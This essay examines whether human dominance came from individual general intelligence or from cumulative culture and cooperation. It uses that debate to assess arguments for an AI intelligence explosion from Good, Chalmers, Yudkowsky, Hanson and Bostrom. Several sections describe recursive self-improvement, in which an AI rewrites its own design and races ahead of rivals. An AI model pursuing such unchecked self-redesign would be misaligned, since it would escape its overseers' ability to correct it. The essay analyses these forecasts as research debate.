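# Why Intelligence Paid Off in the Past: Optimisation Power, Cooperation and the Intelligence Explosion

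## What needs explaining, and the two main explanations

The human and chimpanzee lineages separated roughly six million years ago. Chimpanzees still live in the forests and woodlands of Africa. Humans live almost everywhere, farm nearly half of the habitable land and together weigh about seven times as much as all wild mammals. Most people would attribute this to intelligence, but that answer covers two different claims. One is that each human is a far better general problem-solver than any other animal. The other is that humans share what they know, build on it from one generation to the next and divide up the work, so that a group can do things no member could have worked out alone. Anthropologists and evolutionary biologists debate these explanations, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have joined them because they want to know what will happen if AI systems come to do most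 of the research that produces better AI systems.

### The puzzle in figures

Biomass, the combined weight of living things, is a rough measure of how much of the living world a species has taken over. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that in the 1850s wild mammals on land and at sea weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly the same as humans and their domesticated mammals together. Humans and their animals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes and wild mammals about 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science, Greenspoon's institution. Our World in Data, a website that compiles research statistics, puts the present shares of mammal biomass at 59% for livestock (much of it cattle), 36% for humans and 5% for wild mammals.

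It is harder to say how far this departs from a world without people. In a much-cited comparison, Bar-On and colleagues estimate that humans have raised the biomass of large land mammals (including humans) about 4.5-fold, but they warn that pre-human values are very difficult to estimate. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* partly criticises journalists and campaigners for repeating the figure without the warning.

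Land use shows the same pattern. A thousand years ago, farms took up about 4 million square kilometres, less than 4% of habitable land (land free of ice and desert). They now take up 48 million, or 44%, according to Our World in Data's *Half of the world’s habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024).

The timing is odder than the scale. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) puts the split between humans and chimpanzees at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. Other estimates collected in *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes* range from 5 million to 10.6 million, but any of these dates makes the two species close relatives. Human brains tripled in size over the last two million years, according to a Harvard Magazine article on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. They reached about their present size long before anyone planted a field. Our species appeared some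 300,000 years ago and took barely two centuries to grow from one billion people to eight, according to *Environmental changes and the emergence of zoonoses*. Farming began about 11,000 years ago, when perhaps 4 million humans were alive, a figure given in *Circling the drain*. *Homo sapiens* has therefore spent about 96% of its existence without agriculture, and grew from one billion people to eight in less than the last tenth of one percent.

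Two things need explaining. Something happened in the human line that happened in no other ape line, which suggests a biological change. But for a very long time afterwards, people with brains like ours lived in small numbers with simple tools, which suggests that the biological change was not enough.

### Three questions that people run together

Writers on the subject often switch between three questions: why humans differ from other apes, why people today can do more than people could 50,000 years ago, and what would drive improvement in AI. An explanation that works for one may not work for the others.

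It is easy to confuse explanations of recent human progress with explanations of how humans differ from apes. No living engineer could build a telephone from raw materials without knowledge inherited from thousands of other people. This is strong evidence that inherited knowledge mattered over the last 50,000 years, but it does little to explain the difference between humans and apes, since a chimpanzee given access to the same knowledge would not become an engineer. Similarly, the differences between human and chimpanzee brains can't by themselves explain the steam engine, because people had human brains for hundreds of thousands of years without building one.

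The boundary between the questions is also disputed. Henrich argues that genetic and cultural change have been entwined for more than a million years, so culture is part of the answer to both. He rejects the older view that humans evolved genetically until about 50,000 years ago and then stopped, with culture responsible for everything afterwards. On that view, genes would answer the question about apes and culture would answer the question about history.

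AI developers have some options that neither apes nor ancient humans had. For example, anyone with the files and the hardware can copy a trained AI system along with everything it has learned, which nobody can do with an experienced adult. The explanation for human success may therefore apply differently to AI, or not at all.

### Two accounts

Nick Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) gives a version of the account based on general ability. He writes that humanity owes its position to the ingenuity of its brains, which also produced complex social organisation and the accumulation of science and technology. He suggests that brain power is "arguably" the chief limit on how fast civilisation develops. Eliezer Yudkowsky took a similar line against the economist Robin Hanson in their book-length debate. People who argue this way often speak of *optimisation power*, meaning how strongly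 a process steers the world into outcomes it ranks highly. The smaller the set of outcomes at least as good as the one reached, the more optimisation power it took to get there. Suppose that a panel has ten switches and only one of the 1,024 possible settings lights a lamp. Reliably finding that setting takes much more optimisation power than reliably lighting a lamp that half of the settings would light.

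The rival account starts from how people learn. *Individual learning* is working something out by one's own trial, observation or reasoning. *Social learning* is getting it from others, by imitation, teaching or language. Where social learning is reliable enough, improvements build up over generations into *cumulative culture*, a body of knowledge that no individual could have invented alone. Henrich argues that human success rests on this shared knowledge. He also argues, contrary to the usual story, that the brain grew because there was ever more cultural knowledge worth acquiring and storing, and that natural selection favoured the capacity for culture itself, rather than it arising as a by-product of intelligence.

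Bostrom can accept that social organisation mattered, and Henrich can accept that large brains did. They disagree about which came first and which was scarce. If ability was scarce, a species with better brains would eventually have produced the culture as well. But better brains would not have achieved much without a large, well-connected stock of shared knowledge, if that was what was scarce.

### What "cooperation" covers

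People often sum up the second account as "cooperation", which here means the organisation of many minds. The word covers at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

*Accumulation over time* means that people hand down knowledge and improve it. This doesn't require specialists. In a band where everyone has the same skills, each generation can still leave its children a slightly better fish trap. *Division of labour* means that different people know and do different things at the same time. Ant colonies divide labour but have nothing like a growing stock of learned techniques. *Coordinating institutions* are the rules and organisations that let people who may never meet combine their efforts. Bostrom mentions scientific journals, anonymous peer review and the patent system as ways to raise collective intelligence.

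Henrich gives the example of Britain, which simplified its postal system in 1840 so that anyone could send a letter for a penny. A burst of innovation followed. Much else was happening in Britain in the 1840s, but if cheaper letters caused the innovation, the case shows the value of an institution that lets ideas circulate. The reform did not change what people had inherited from earlier generations, and a critic who doubts that division of labour mattered among early humans could accept the whole account.

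### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good connected this to AI in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an *intelligence explosion*, in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

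The argument depends on repetition, which Good left implicit. Ord (2026) makes it explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*: one AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than its predecessor at intellectual work, including creating the next. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, had earlier set out the argument as premises so that sceptics could see which claims they might reject. In his version, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; soon after that, AI more intelligent than any human; and soon after that, AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He makes each step conditional on nothing, such as war or a decision to stop, preventing intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others. He also grants that the argument assumes intelligence exists and can be measured and compared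 between systems.

Good's argument also leaves open how much better each machine would be than the one that designed it. If the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, the machines improve forever but never get more than 20 points above where they started. An explosion requires gains that do not shrink so quickly, and whether redesigns would produce such gains is an empirical question.

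In the loop now usually called *recursive self-improvement*, AI contributes to the research that produces better AI, which then contributes more. Ord uses the term whether humans still do nearly all the work or none of it, and whether the loop dies out or explodes. An *intelligence explosion* is the special case in which the loop produces a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability.

Three quantities strongly influence which kind of loop occurs. *Generation time* is how long one trip round the loop takes, from one AI system to its improved successor. The *duplication penalty*, λ (lambda), is an exponent that measures how much research output rises when more researchers work at once. It is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice as much, because they repeat one another's work and have to coordinate. The *rising difficulty of ideas*, β (beta), is an exponent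 that measures how much harder progress becomes as people use up the easier ideas. If β is 1, each doubling of the technology's level halves the percentage rate at which the same workforce improves it.

### Faster minds, better minds and more minds

Good wrote of machines that surpass us without saying in what way. In his 2014 book, Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds across the board, and distinguishes three forms he thinks it could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them.

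A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. Electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons, which makes the idea more plausible. *Quality superintelligence*, an online reference entry by Pablo and Leo, defines a *quality superintelligence* as "at least as fast as the typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent". It could do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, and Bostrom compares the difference to that between humans and other animals. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system. Adding members or organising them better can improve it.

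Adding speed and adding members are not interchangeable. A person who thinks and types ten times faster will find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel will find it only a little sooner than one would. A collective can use its numbers only on work that splits into parts, and it loses some of the benefit to communication between the parts. This suggests that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable collective can, and the reading-group guide nearly reaches that conclusion. It makes one exception, because the members of a group often bring different knowledge and approaches, but qualifies this by noting that a single fast mind could vary its approach too.

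Readers of the guide had a related disagreement about what happens when science adds people. One used lists of important advances to argue that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and he blamed poor organisation. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The count was unpublished and deserves little weight, but the disagreement shows a real difficulty. A severe duplication penalty and a steep rise in the difficulty of ideas both predict falling output per researcher, so we cannot tell them apart from the raw trend alone.

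In his history of the idea, Chalmers describes much the same trio as three explosions. Good's is an explosion of intelligence. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion of speed. If designers at human level take two years to double the speed of computers, and then run on those computers themselves, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the whole infinite series is over within four years, though physical limits would stop it before then. Solomonoff also discussed a fast-growing population of artificial AI researchers, which Chalmers calls a population explosion. Chalmers notes that speed and intelligence are logically independent, so one could explode without the other.

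### Why the answer might matter

The usual argument from apes to machines is that a modest change in the design of a mind can have very large effects, because humans and chimpanzees are close relatives but differ enormously in what they can do. If that difference came from general ability, an AI project that found the corresponding improvement might make large gains quickly and on its own. Bostrom's essay describes such a scenario, in which a system improves itself in ever shorter cycles and reaches radical superintelligence within weeks or hours. If the difference came instead from the slow growth of shared knowledge among many people, we would expect AI progress to depend on many systems and institutions, and to go no faster than knowledge can move between them.

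This is a claim about both the speed and the form of improvement. Improvement is *local* if one project or system pulls far ahead, and *dispersed* if the gains spread across many. Speed can affect form. Ord points out that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

Still, cooperation could produce a single winner, and general ability could produce many. A *multi-agent system* is a set of AI agents, often copies of one model, that work on a task together. A single company that ran a million such agents would have both a collective of minds and a local lead. And a better design for an individual mind, once published or stolen, could reach a dozen laboratories within a year. The difference between Bostrom's forms of superintelligence may also matter most at the start, since a superintelligence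 of any one form could in time build the others.

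## The case that general optimising ability explains the gains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gave the most detailed version of the account based on general ability in a series of blog posts in 2008, many of them replies to Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both sides ("foom" is their word for a very fast intelligence explosion). Yudkowsky treats natural selection and human thought as two optimisation processes of very different quality, and argues that a machine able to redesign itself would differ from both.

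### Natural selection and brains

Natural selection has no foresight. Genes mutate at random, and variants that leave more descendants become more common. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses standard formulas from population genetics to show how slow this is. A mutation that raises its bearers' fitness by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population, so most useful mutations are lost by chance. A mutation that does spread takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the number of individuals. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage therefore has about a 6% chance of spreading, and would take about 875 generations to do so, or some 22,000 years in a species with 25-year generations.

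Some designs are almost out of reach for evolution. Freely rotating wheels are very rare in living things because a half-formed wheel is no use to the animal that has it, whereas an engineer can picture the finished wheel and work backwards.

Most animal brains did little to change this. A cat learns throughout its life, but what it has learned is lost when it dies. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither could work out how to build the other's structure. In Yudkowsky's example, a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Human designs also accumulate, because people pass them on in speech and writing.

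That last point amounts to cumulative culture. Yudkowsky claims that the brain made this accumulation possible, not that clever individuals did everything alone. He thinks people overlook the brain's role because everyone has one, and remarks that telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would achieve little.

Yudkowsky argues that brains are much faster than selection because they can use abstraction. Someone who understands why one design failed can rule out a thousand similar ones without building them. He dramatised this in *Surprised by Brains*, a 2008 dialogue between two observers who have watched evolution for billions of years and are arguing about the first humans. The Believer predicts that brains will soon be able to design complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic finds this absurd, and asks why chimpanzees, which share 95% of their genome with humans, won't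 be 95% as good at trading ideas. The Believer can only guess that there may be a threshold in the nature of thinking, or that learning may compound during childhood. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, the next post in the series, Yudkowsky offered another guess, that one improvement led to the next. Getting better at modelling other individuals, for instance, may have helped our ancestors to model themselves.

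When a reader asked whether the dialogue was just an analogy, Yudkowsky said it was, and added that if it proved anything, the debate would be over. The dialogue shows that an observer who extrapolated from the past would have failed to predict the arrival of humans, but it can't show how often such surprises happen.

### Improving the improver

The 2008 argument centres on the distinction between improving an object and improving the process that improves it. When selection produces a better amoeba, the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection continues as before. Sex changed the process itself by combining genes from two parents, which altered how later organisms evolved. Yudkowsky thinks such changes have been rare and that biologists are right to divide the history of life by them.

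He sees human history in the same way. People have improved ploughs, ships and computers, but with brains much like those of the first farmers. Writing and science changed how people think, but he considers their effect shallow compared with that of the brain itself. He wrote that the training in rational thinking available in 2008 could not turn a randomly chosen person into Einstein.

An AI that could rewrite its own design would remove this limit, because the system doing the improving would also be the one being improved. In human evolution, the effort spent on design came from outside, at a fairly steady rate. In a self-improving system, the quality reached so far determines how fast further effort arrives. Quality then grows exponentially over time, even if each unit of effort adds the same amount of quality.

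Closing the loop is not enough, however, and Yudkowsky gives two examples of loops that stopped producing gains. An optimising compiler makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can run it on itself. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster, so it does 20% more optimising in the same time. The second pass brings the total gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%, but the total never passes 25%. The other example is EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It had rules of thumb for solving problems and other rules that could revise any rule, including themselves. It became champion at a space-battle game called Traveller, then ran out of useful changes to make, even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky says that it lacked insight, by which he means the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. That may be right, but anyone can say this of a program after it stalls,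 and he gives no way to check beforehand whether a program has insight.

In his 2013 paper, he uses a number from nuclear physics to distinguish loops that fizzle from loops that explode. The number, *k*, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, a chain reaction dies out. In the first artificial reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose this slowly only because the reaction depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that emerge late. With the same *k* and no such delay, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The time each generation takes can therefore matter as much as the gain in each generation.

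Yudkowsky uses *k* loosely for the return on investing intelligence in more intelligence. If *k* is below 1, self-improvement gradually stops. If it is slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth gradually, much as the world economy has grown. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. Yudkowsky expects a *k* well above 1 and a short generation time, because an AI could rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

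### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure optimisation power in another 2008 post, *Optimization*. It compares the number of possible outcomes with the number at least as good as the one reached:

bits = log₂(possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

Finding the setting that lights the lamp with ten switches scores 10 bits, because only 1 setting in 1,024 works. If four settings lit it, finding one would score 8 bits, and if half the settings lit it, finding one would score 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the target, so 20 bits means hitting a target of about one in a million.

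The score does not account for the resources used. Someone who tries all 1,024 settings earns the same 10 bits as an electrician who finds the right one first time by looking at the wiring. As one reader pointed out, exhaustive search is usually the best method if nobody counts the time it takes. Yudkowsky therefore treats intelligence as *efficient* optimisation, and suggests dividing optimisation power by the resources used. In 2013 he added that the efficiency should extend across many domains, to exclude machines that only play chess.

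You also need to know what the system prefers. An observer who is free to assign it any preferences could describe any behaviour as perfect optimisation, even a rock's, by saying that the rock "wants" to lie still. Yudkowsky replies that we should credit a system with goals only when this helps us predict what it will do. There is also no single correct way to count the possible outcomes of something like a war, and he accepts that exact measurement is impossible outside small, formal problems.

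The measure also doesn't show how much of the optimisation power belongs to the individual, and this omission matters more for explaining why humans succeeded. A reader observed that the same person could build a far better vehicle today than in the early 1900s, and on a desert island might manage only a litter. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he wrote of optimisation *processes* rather than optimisers. He said that building a nuclear power station takes an economy and a history of science. The measure therefore can't decide between the two accounts, because modern humanity would score very high whether the credit belongs to brains or to inherited knowledge. In 2013 Yudkowsky warned that the measure corresponds poorly to anything historians can observe, and turned to evidence from human evolution instead.

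### What the growth of the brain shows

The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to the immune system or to muscle. If natural selection has had time to balance these uses, an extra unit of energy should add the same number of descendants wherever the body uses it.

Suppose that a mutation allows the brain to do the same work on 19% of the body's energy. If further thinking were worth little, we would expect the brain to shrink and the saved energy to go elsewhere. But over human evolution, brains grew to around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that improvements in the brain's design made additional brain tissue *more* worthwhile. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting becomes more efficient, people may spend more on it in total because they use much more light.

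He also argues from timing. About 3.2 million years separate the early ape-like *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and only about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from us. If each advance had been ten times as hard as the last, the later interval should have been far longer. Yudkowsky admits that these markers are arbitrary and that nobody has shown the two steps were equally large. He relies more on the overall record of brain size, tools and campfires, which looks to him like steady or slightly accelerating progress. He concludes that if steady outside pressure produced steady gains, a system that improves itself, and so applies ever more pressure, should accelerate.

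This argument needs several assumptions, most of which Yudkowsky discusses. One is that selection for intelligence didn't intensify much. If it did, steady growth could hide diminishing returns, because each improvement might have needed more selection than the last. Yudkowsky thinks selection probably did intensify, since competition among hominids would have depended more on brains as they did more with them. But he argues that this can hide only so much. A mutation with an advantage of only 0.1% has a 0.2% chance of spreading through the population, so if each improvement had brought only a tiny benefit, evolution would nearly have stopped.

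However, the limit applies to reproductive advantage, which isn't the same as better thinking. Yudkowsky mentions sexual selection as one way a small improvement in thinking could bring a large reproductive advantage. If everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, being slightly cleverer is disproportionately rewarded.

Culture is a larger problem for Yudkowsky's argument. Henrich argues that larger brains became more useful as there was more knowledge worth learning, which would produce the same growth in brain size. The fossils would then be evidence that intelligence remained an advantage in a species with a growing culture, which is a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky needs.

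He also assumes that engineers won't find the later steps unusually hard. Engineers can plan, so he expects them to have an easier time producing anything that blind selection produced. He would be "astonished" if it took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, since the two brains have nearly everything in common. This isn't persuasive, because engineers aren't copying brains in evolutionary order. For example, AI systems wrote fluent essays before any robot could climb and forage like a chimpanzee.

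Finally, observers can only find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. Yudkowsky compares this to lockpickers who must open five very hard locks in five hours. Nearly all fail, but the few who succeed will tend to have spent similar amounts of time on each lock, even if some locks were much harder than others. By the same reasoning, any extremely improbable steps towards intelligence should be spread widely over Earth's history, so the short period from *Australopithecus* to humans is unlikely to include one.

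Yudkowsky says that brain size reveals very little about the actual numbers. He adds that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, so selection for size alone can't have been strong recently. But he does rule out the claim that each gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware, because a fourfold increase in brain size, along with better design, was enough.

### More brains or better brains

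People reached the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, but there are also far more people, and they can talk to each other. Yudkowsky points out that the more of the achievement we attribute to population size and communication, the less we can attribute to individual brains.

Yudkowsky then considers an objection to his own view. Most of the human advantage may have come from crossing a threshold, after which knowledge could accumulate. A species can cross that threshold only once, so there would be no reason to expect a machine with a better brain to gain over humans what humans gained over chimpanzees. One might reply that humans share knowledge very badly, and that machines able to copy whole skills would do much better. But going from no accumulation to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot. Against this, Yudkowsky asks why the printing press, which only improved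 on writing, seems to have had such large effects.

He concludes that humans have probably crossed real thresholds, but that such a young species is unlikely to have crossed them all. We can't rewrite our own brains or run them on more hardware, for example. He bases this on plausibility, and says himself that growth records can hardly confirm or refute it. This conclusion also makes his forecast less dependent on his account of history than it first appears. Even if past gains came from sharing knowledge, machines that share it perfectly could still pull far ahead.

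Yudkowsky thinks groups gain little from size. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. The team played far better than its best individual members could have, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky attributes the loss to the difficulty of transferring knowledge between people, since no one could copy an expert's skill to the other voters. In a later note he conceded that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which substantially weakens the example. It is also only one game, and in chess a single bad move can undo many good ones.

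He makes the same claim about science, where he thinks an extra decade is worth much more than extra scientists. If so, better minds would be worth more than additional ones. But he acknowledges that he is judging most fields from a great distance, and that harder problems could explain part of the pattern.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's 2014 book expresses the question as a simple ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

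Optimisation power here means the amount of design effort going into the system, adjusted for quality. This differs from the quantity Yudkowsky measures in bits. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires.

Suppose that an AI is at level 100 on some scale, that human researchers supply 10 units of effort a year, and that each point of improvement costs 2 units. The AI improves by 5 points a year. Now let the AI join in, contributing effort equal to a tenth of its own level. Total effort doubles to 20 and the rate rises to 10 points a year. What happens next depends on recalcitrance:

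| AI's level | Effort per year | Points gained per year if recalcitrance stays at 2 | Points gained per year if recalcitrance rises in proportion to level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 | 30 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 400 | 50 | 25 | 6.25 |

If recalcitrance stays constant as the AI improves itself, progress keeps accelerating. If recalcitrance rises with the AI's level, progress slows towards 5 points a year, even though the AI is still improving itself and doing more and more of the work.

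The formula helps locate a disagreement but can't settle it, because recalcitrance is effort divided by progress, so the equation fits any history. It yields a prediction only if someone can estimate recalcitrance in advance. In these terms, Yudkowsky argues from brain evolution that recalcitrance did not rise steeply between apes and humans.

### Hanson's objection

In their published debate, Hanson called Yudkowsky's scheme "meta-level determinism". On Hanson's reading, it ranks innovations by how fundamental they are. New optimisation processes, such as natural selection or human brains with culture, matter most. Changes to how a process works, such as sex or writing, come next, and ordinary inventions matter least. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky gave no theoretical argument for this ranking and was setting a new, untested theory against well-tried social science ideas about what drives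 innovation.

Hanson tested the ranking by checking whether the deepest innovations coincided with the greatest accelerations in history, as they should if it were right. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago, he judged that perhaps two changed how evolution works and none was a new optimisation process. He granted that the record is too poor for this to count heavily. He considers the accelerations that came with farming and industry similar in size to the one that came with humans. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote did little to help grow crops. He also doubts that scientific thinking caused industry, since it had appeared in many places before without much effect. He guesses that networks of specialists made the difference, once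 the economy was large and dense enough to support them.

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was overinterpreting him and that he hadn't been thinking of farming as a major innovation. He thought it mattered indirectly, by feeding more people and eventually supporting cities, where specialists invented writing. He also questioned what Hanson meant by growth in capability. A wolf that hunts 20% better but needs 10% more energy may be better designed, but the number of wolves could fall where prey is limited.

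Hanson then asked why we should expect a deep innovation to cause a future acceleration if deep innovations did not cause the past ones.

This question seriously weakens Yudkowsky's case. He can keep his causal argument about self-redesign, but once he disowns the historical predictions, the history of life no longer supports it.

Hanson's other challenge was about a real attempt to build tools that improve tools. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to do this, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have had such a lead in such a general technology. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argues that this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

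Yudkowsky answered that a computer made Engelbart's team perhaps 10% better at the relevant work, and that a computer mouse doesn't design better mice. The result might have been different if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. The 10% was a guess, and Hanson thought it much too low. Still, the reply shows where they disagree. Hanson expects even a self-modifying AI to need many small discoveries, and points out that being able to change your own design doesn't make you wise enough to change it well. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable AI to make those discoveries itself. They also disagreed about whether the discoveries would leak to rival projects.

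### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it. For example, a driver might predict a traffic jam and steer by taking another road to avoid it. They attribute humanity's position to its ability to do both across a far wider range of subjects than any other animal can.

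They expect machines to go further, partly because electronic hardware runs much faster than neurons and because people can copy a trained system. They define superintelligence as a mind much better than any human at almost every problem of prediction and steering. This definition concerns only what the system can do, so it covers both a machine that people trained and one that redesigned itself.

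## The case that culture and cooperation explain the gains

In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two ships to find the Northwest Passage, a sea route along the northern coast of North America. He had a hand-picked crew, a large library and enough food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and when food ran short the men left on foot. All of them died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tins. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on the same island for centuries. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903 and learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothes, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. He then completed the first voyage through the passage.

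Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, treat the fate of Franklin's expedition as a natural experiment. Franklin's men had the same kind of brains as the Netsilik and two years to work out how to survive, but they starved in a place rich in game. Boyd and his co-authors accept that people are cleverer than other animals, but argue that nobody is nearly clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. They attribute our success to an unusual ability to learn from each other.

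Hunting a seal in winter shows how much there is to learn. Seals keep breathing holes open in the sea ice, and the hunter has to find a hole under snow deep enough to muffle his footsteps. He opens it, smells it to check that a seal still uses it, and feels the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler to plan his thrust. Then he covers most of the hole again, hangs a bit of down over the gap and waits, sometimes for hours, until the down moves. He also needs a harpoon with a detachable head, a line of braided sinew, and clothes warm enough to stand still in at −30 °C. Making most of these requires further techniques, such as sewing waterproof seams with a needle finer than the thread.

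### Pinker's cognitive niche

Franklin's fate counts against the idea that clever people can invent a way of life from scratch in a couple of years. Few defenders of general ability believe that, and Pinker, the main opponent of Boyd and his co-authors, doesn't either. Pinker's *The cognitive niche* (2010) starts from a puzzle raised by Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin. Wallace thought that abstract intelligence would have been useless to early humans, and that natural selection therefore couldn't have produced it.

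Pinker argues that intelligence helped our ancestors get food. Plants and animals defend themselves with poisons, shells, stealth and speed, which can improve only over many generations. People can reason about cause and effect and find a way round a defence within a lifetime. His examples in *The cognitive niche* include weapons, traps, driving game in groups and removing the poison from plants.

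Pinker gives cooperation a large part in this. *Did humans evolve to fill a “cognitive niche”?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2010) reports his view that social life, reasoning and skilled hands evolved together, and that each made the others more useful. Language and long childhoods developed alongside them. Boyd and colleagues quote other supporters of the cognitive niche, who write of a "ratchet-like accumulation of knowledge".

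Both sides accept that knowledge accumulates, but they disagree about how it improves. Pinker argues that someone works out why a technique is better, and others then learn this easily by listening or watching. Boyd and his colleagues think that techniques mostly improve through generations of copying, small changes and choosing whom to copy, so the people who use a technique often don't know why it works.

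### Why copying alone adds nothing

Boyd and his co-authors say that being able to copy does not necessarily benefit a species, even though it lets everyone else acquire one person's discovery with almost no effort. They base this on a result that the anthropologist Alan Rogers published in 1988.

Suppose the right hunting technique yields 10 units of food and working it out uses up 2, so a person who learns alone ends up with 8. Someone who copies keeps those 2 units. While copiers are rare, they nearly always copy a person who has worked out the right technique, so they get close to 10 and copying spreads. As it spreads, more people copy other copiers, and conditions may have changed since anyone last worked out the technique. Once only 80% of copied techniques still work, copiers also average 8, and copying stops spreading. Everyone then averages 8, as they did before anyone could copy.

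Copiers in this model are free riders because they use information without producing any. Copying makes the whole population better off only if it also improves the knowledge available. Boyd and colleagues describe three ways this could happen.

People can be selective about when to copy. A hunter who happens to see how a certain colour of ice behaves after a thaw can trust that observation, while others who haven't seen it copy him. If people couldn't copy, everyone would have to rely on whatever evidence they came across, however poor.

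People can also begin where the last generation stopped, while animals that can't copy others have to start from scratch each generation. If a bow is already fairly good, about half of all small random changes will improve it, but a large random change will almost always make it worse. Someone who inherits a good bow can therefore improve it just by tinkering.

Finally, learners can copy whoever does best. Suppose your uncle's bow shoots further than yours, and it is thicker and has a different sinew plait. You copy both features, although only the plait matters. If you combine his plait with the shape used by the best bowyer in the next village, you may end up with a better bow than either of theirs, even though nobody had a new idea.

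### Practices that people don't understand

If Boyd and his colleagues are right, there should be useful customs whose users can't explain them. In Fiji, food taboos stop pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating several sea creatures that often contain toxins. The women agree about what to avoid but give different reasons. Cooks in the Americas put chilli in meat long before anyone knew that microbes existed. The chilli probably killed dangerous microbes, but cooks had to overcome a natural dislike of its taste. In experiments, children copy pointless steps, which suggests that people readily adopt practices they don't understand.

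The Fijian case is the better evidence, because researchers asked the women for their reasons, whereas the chilli case depends on a guess about what the custom was good for. Both show that people can keep up a useful practice without understanding it, but not how the practice began. Boyd and his co-authors acknowledge that harmful customs can also spread when people copy without understanding.

One invention that is well documented from its beginning gives more mixed evidence. Inuit hunters in West Greenland couldn't use guns from their kayaks, because the boat veered off course while they took aim. In 1824 a respected hunter, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which failed. He then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of European ships' rudders. It was noisy and kept coming loose, but younger hunters copied it anyway, perhaps because of his standing. Their plates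 were so badly made that they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, and the plates worked there. Hunters spent the next fifty years refining the design. Luck and copying contributed much to the design, but it began with a man who understood the problem and looked for a solution, as Pinker would expect.

Boyd and his co-authors also argue from a comparison of species. Chimpanzees solve problems that baffle monkeys, and monkeys are far cleverer than opossums, but none of them lives in anything like the range of habitats that humans do. Flexible thinking therefore varies widely between species without much effect on their range, while the capacity for culture differs sharply between humans and their nearest relatives. However, *The origins of human cumulative culture* disputes this sharp difference. Researchers have found that other species have, to some degree, most of the abilities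 once thought to explain human culture, such as teaching and understanding what others have in mind. If so, either flexible thinking or the capacity for culture could have had large effects only beyond a certain level, and the comparison doesn't favour one explanation over the other.

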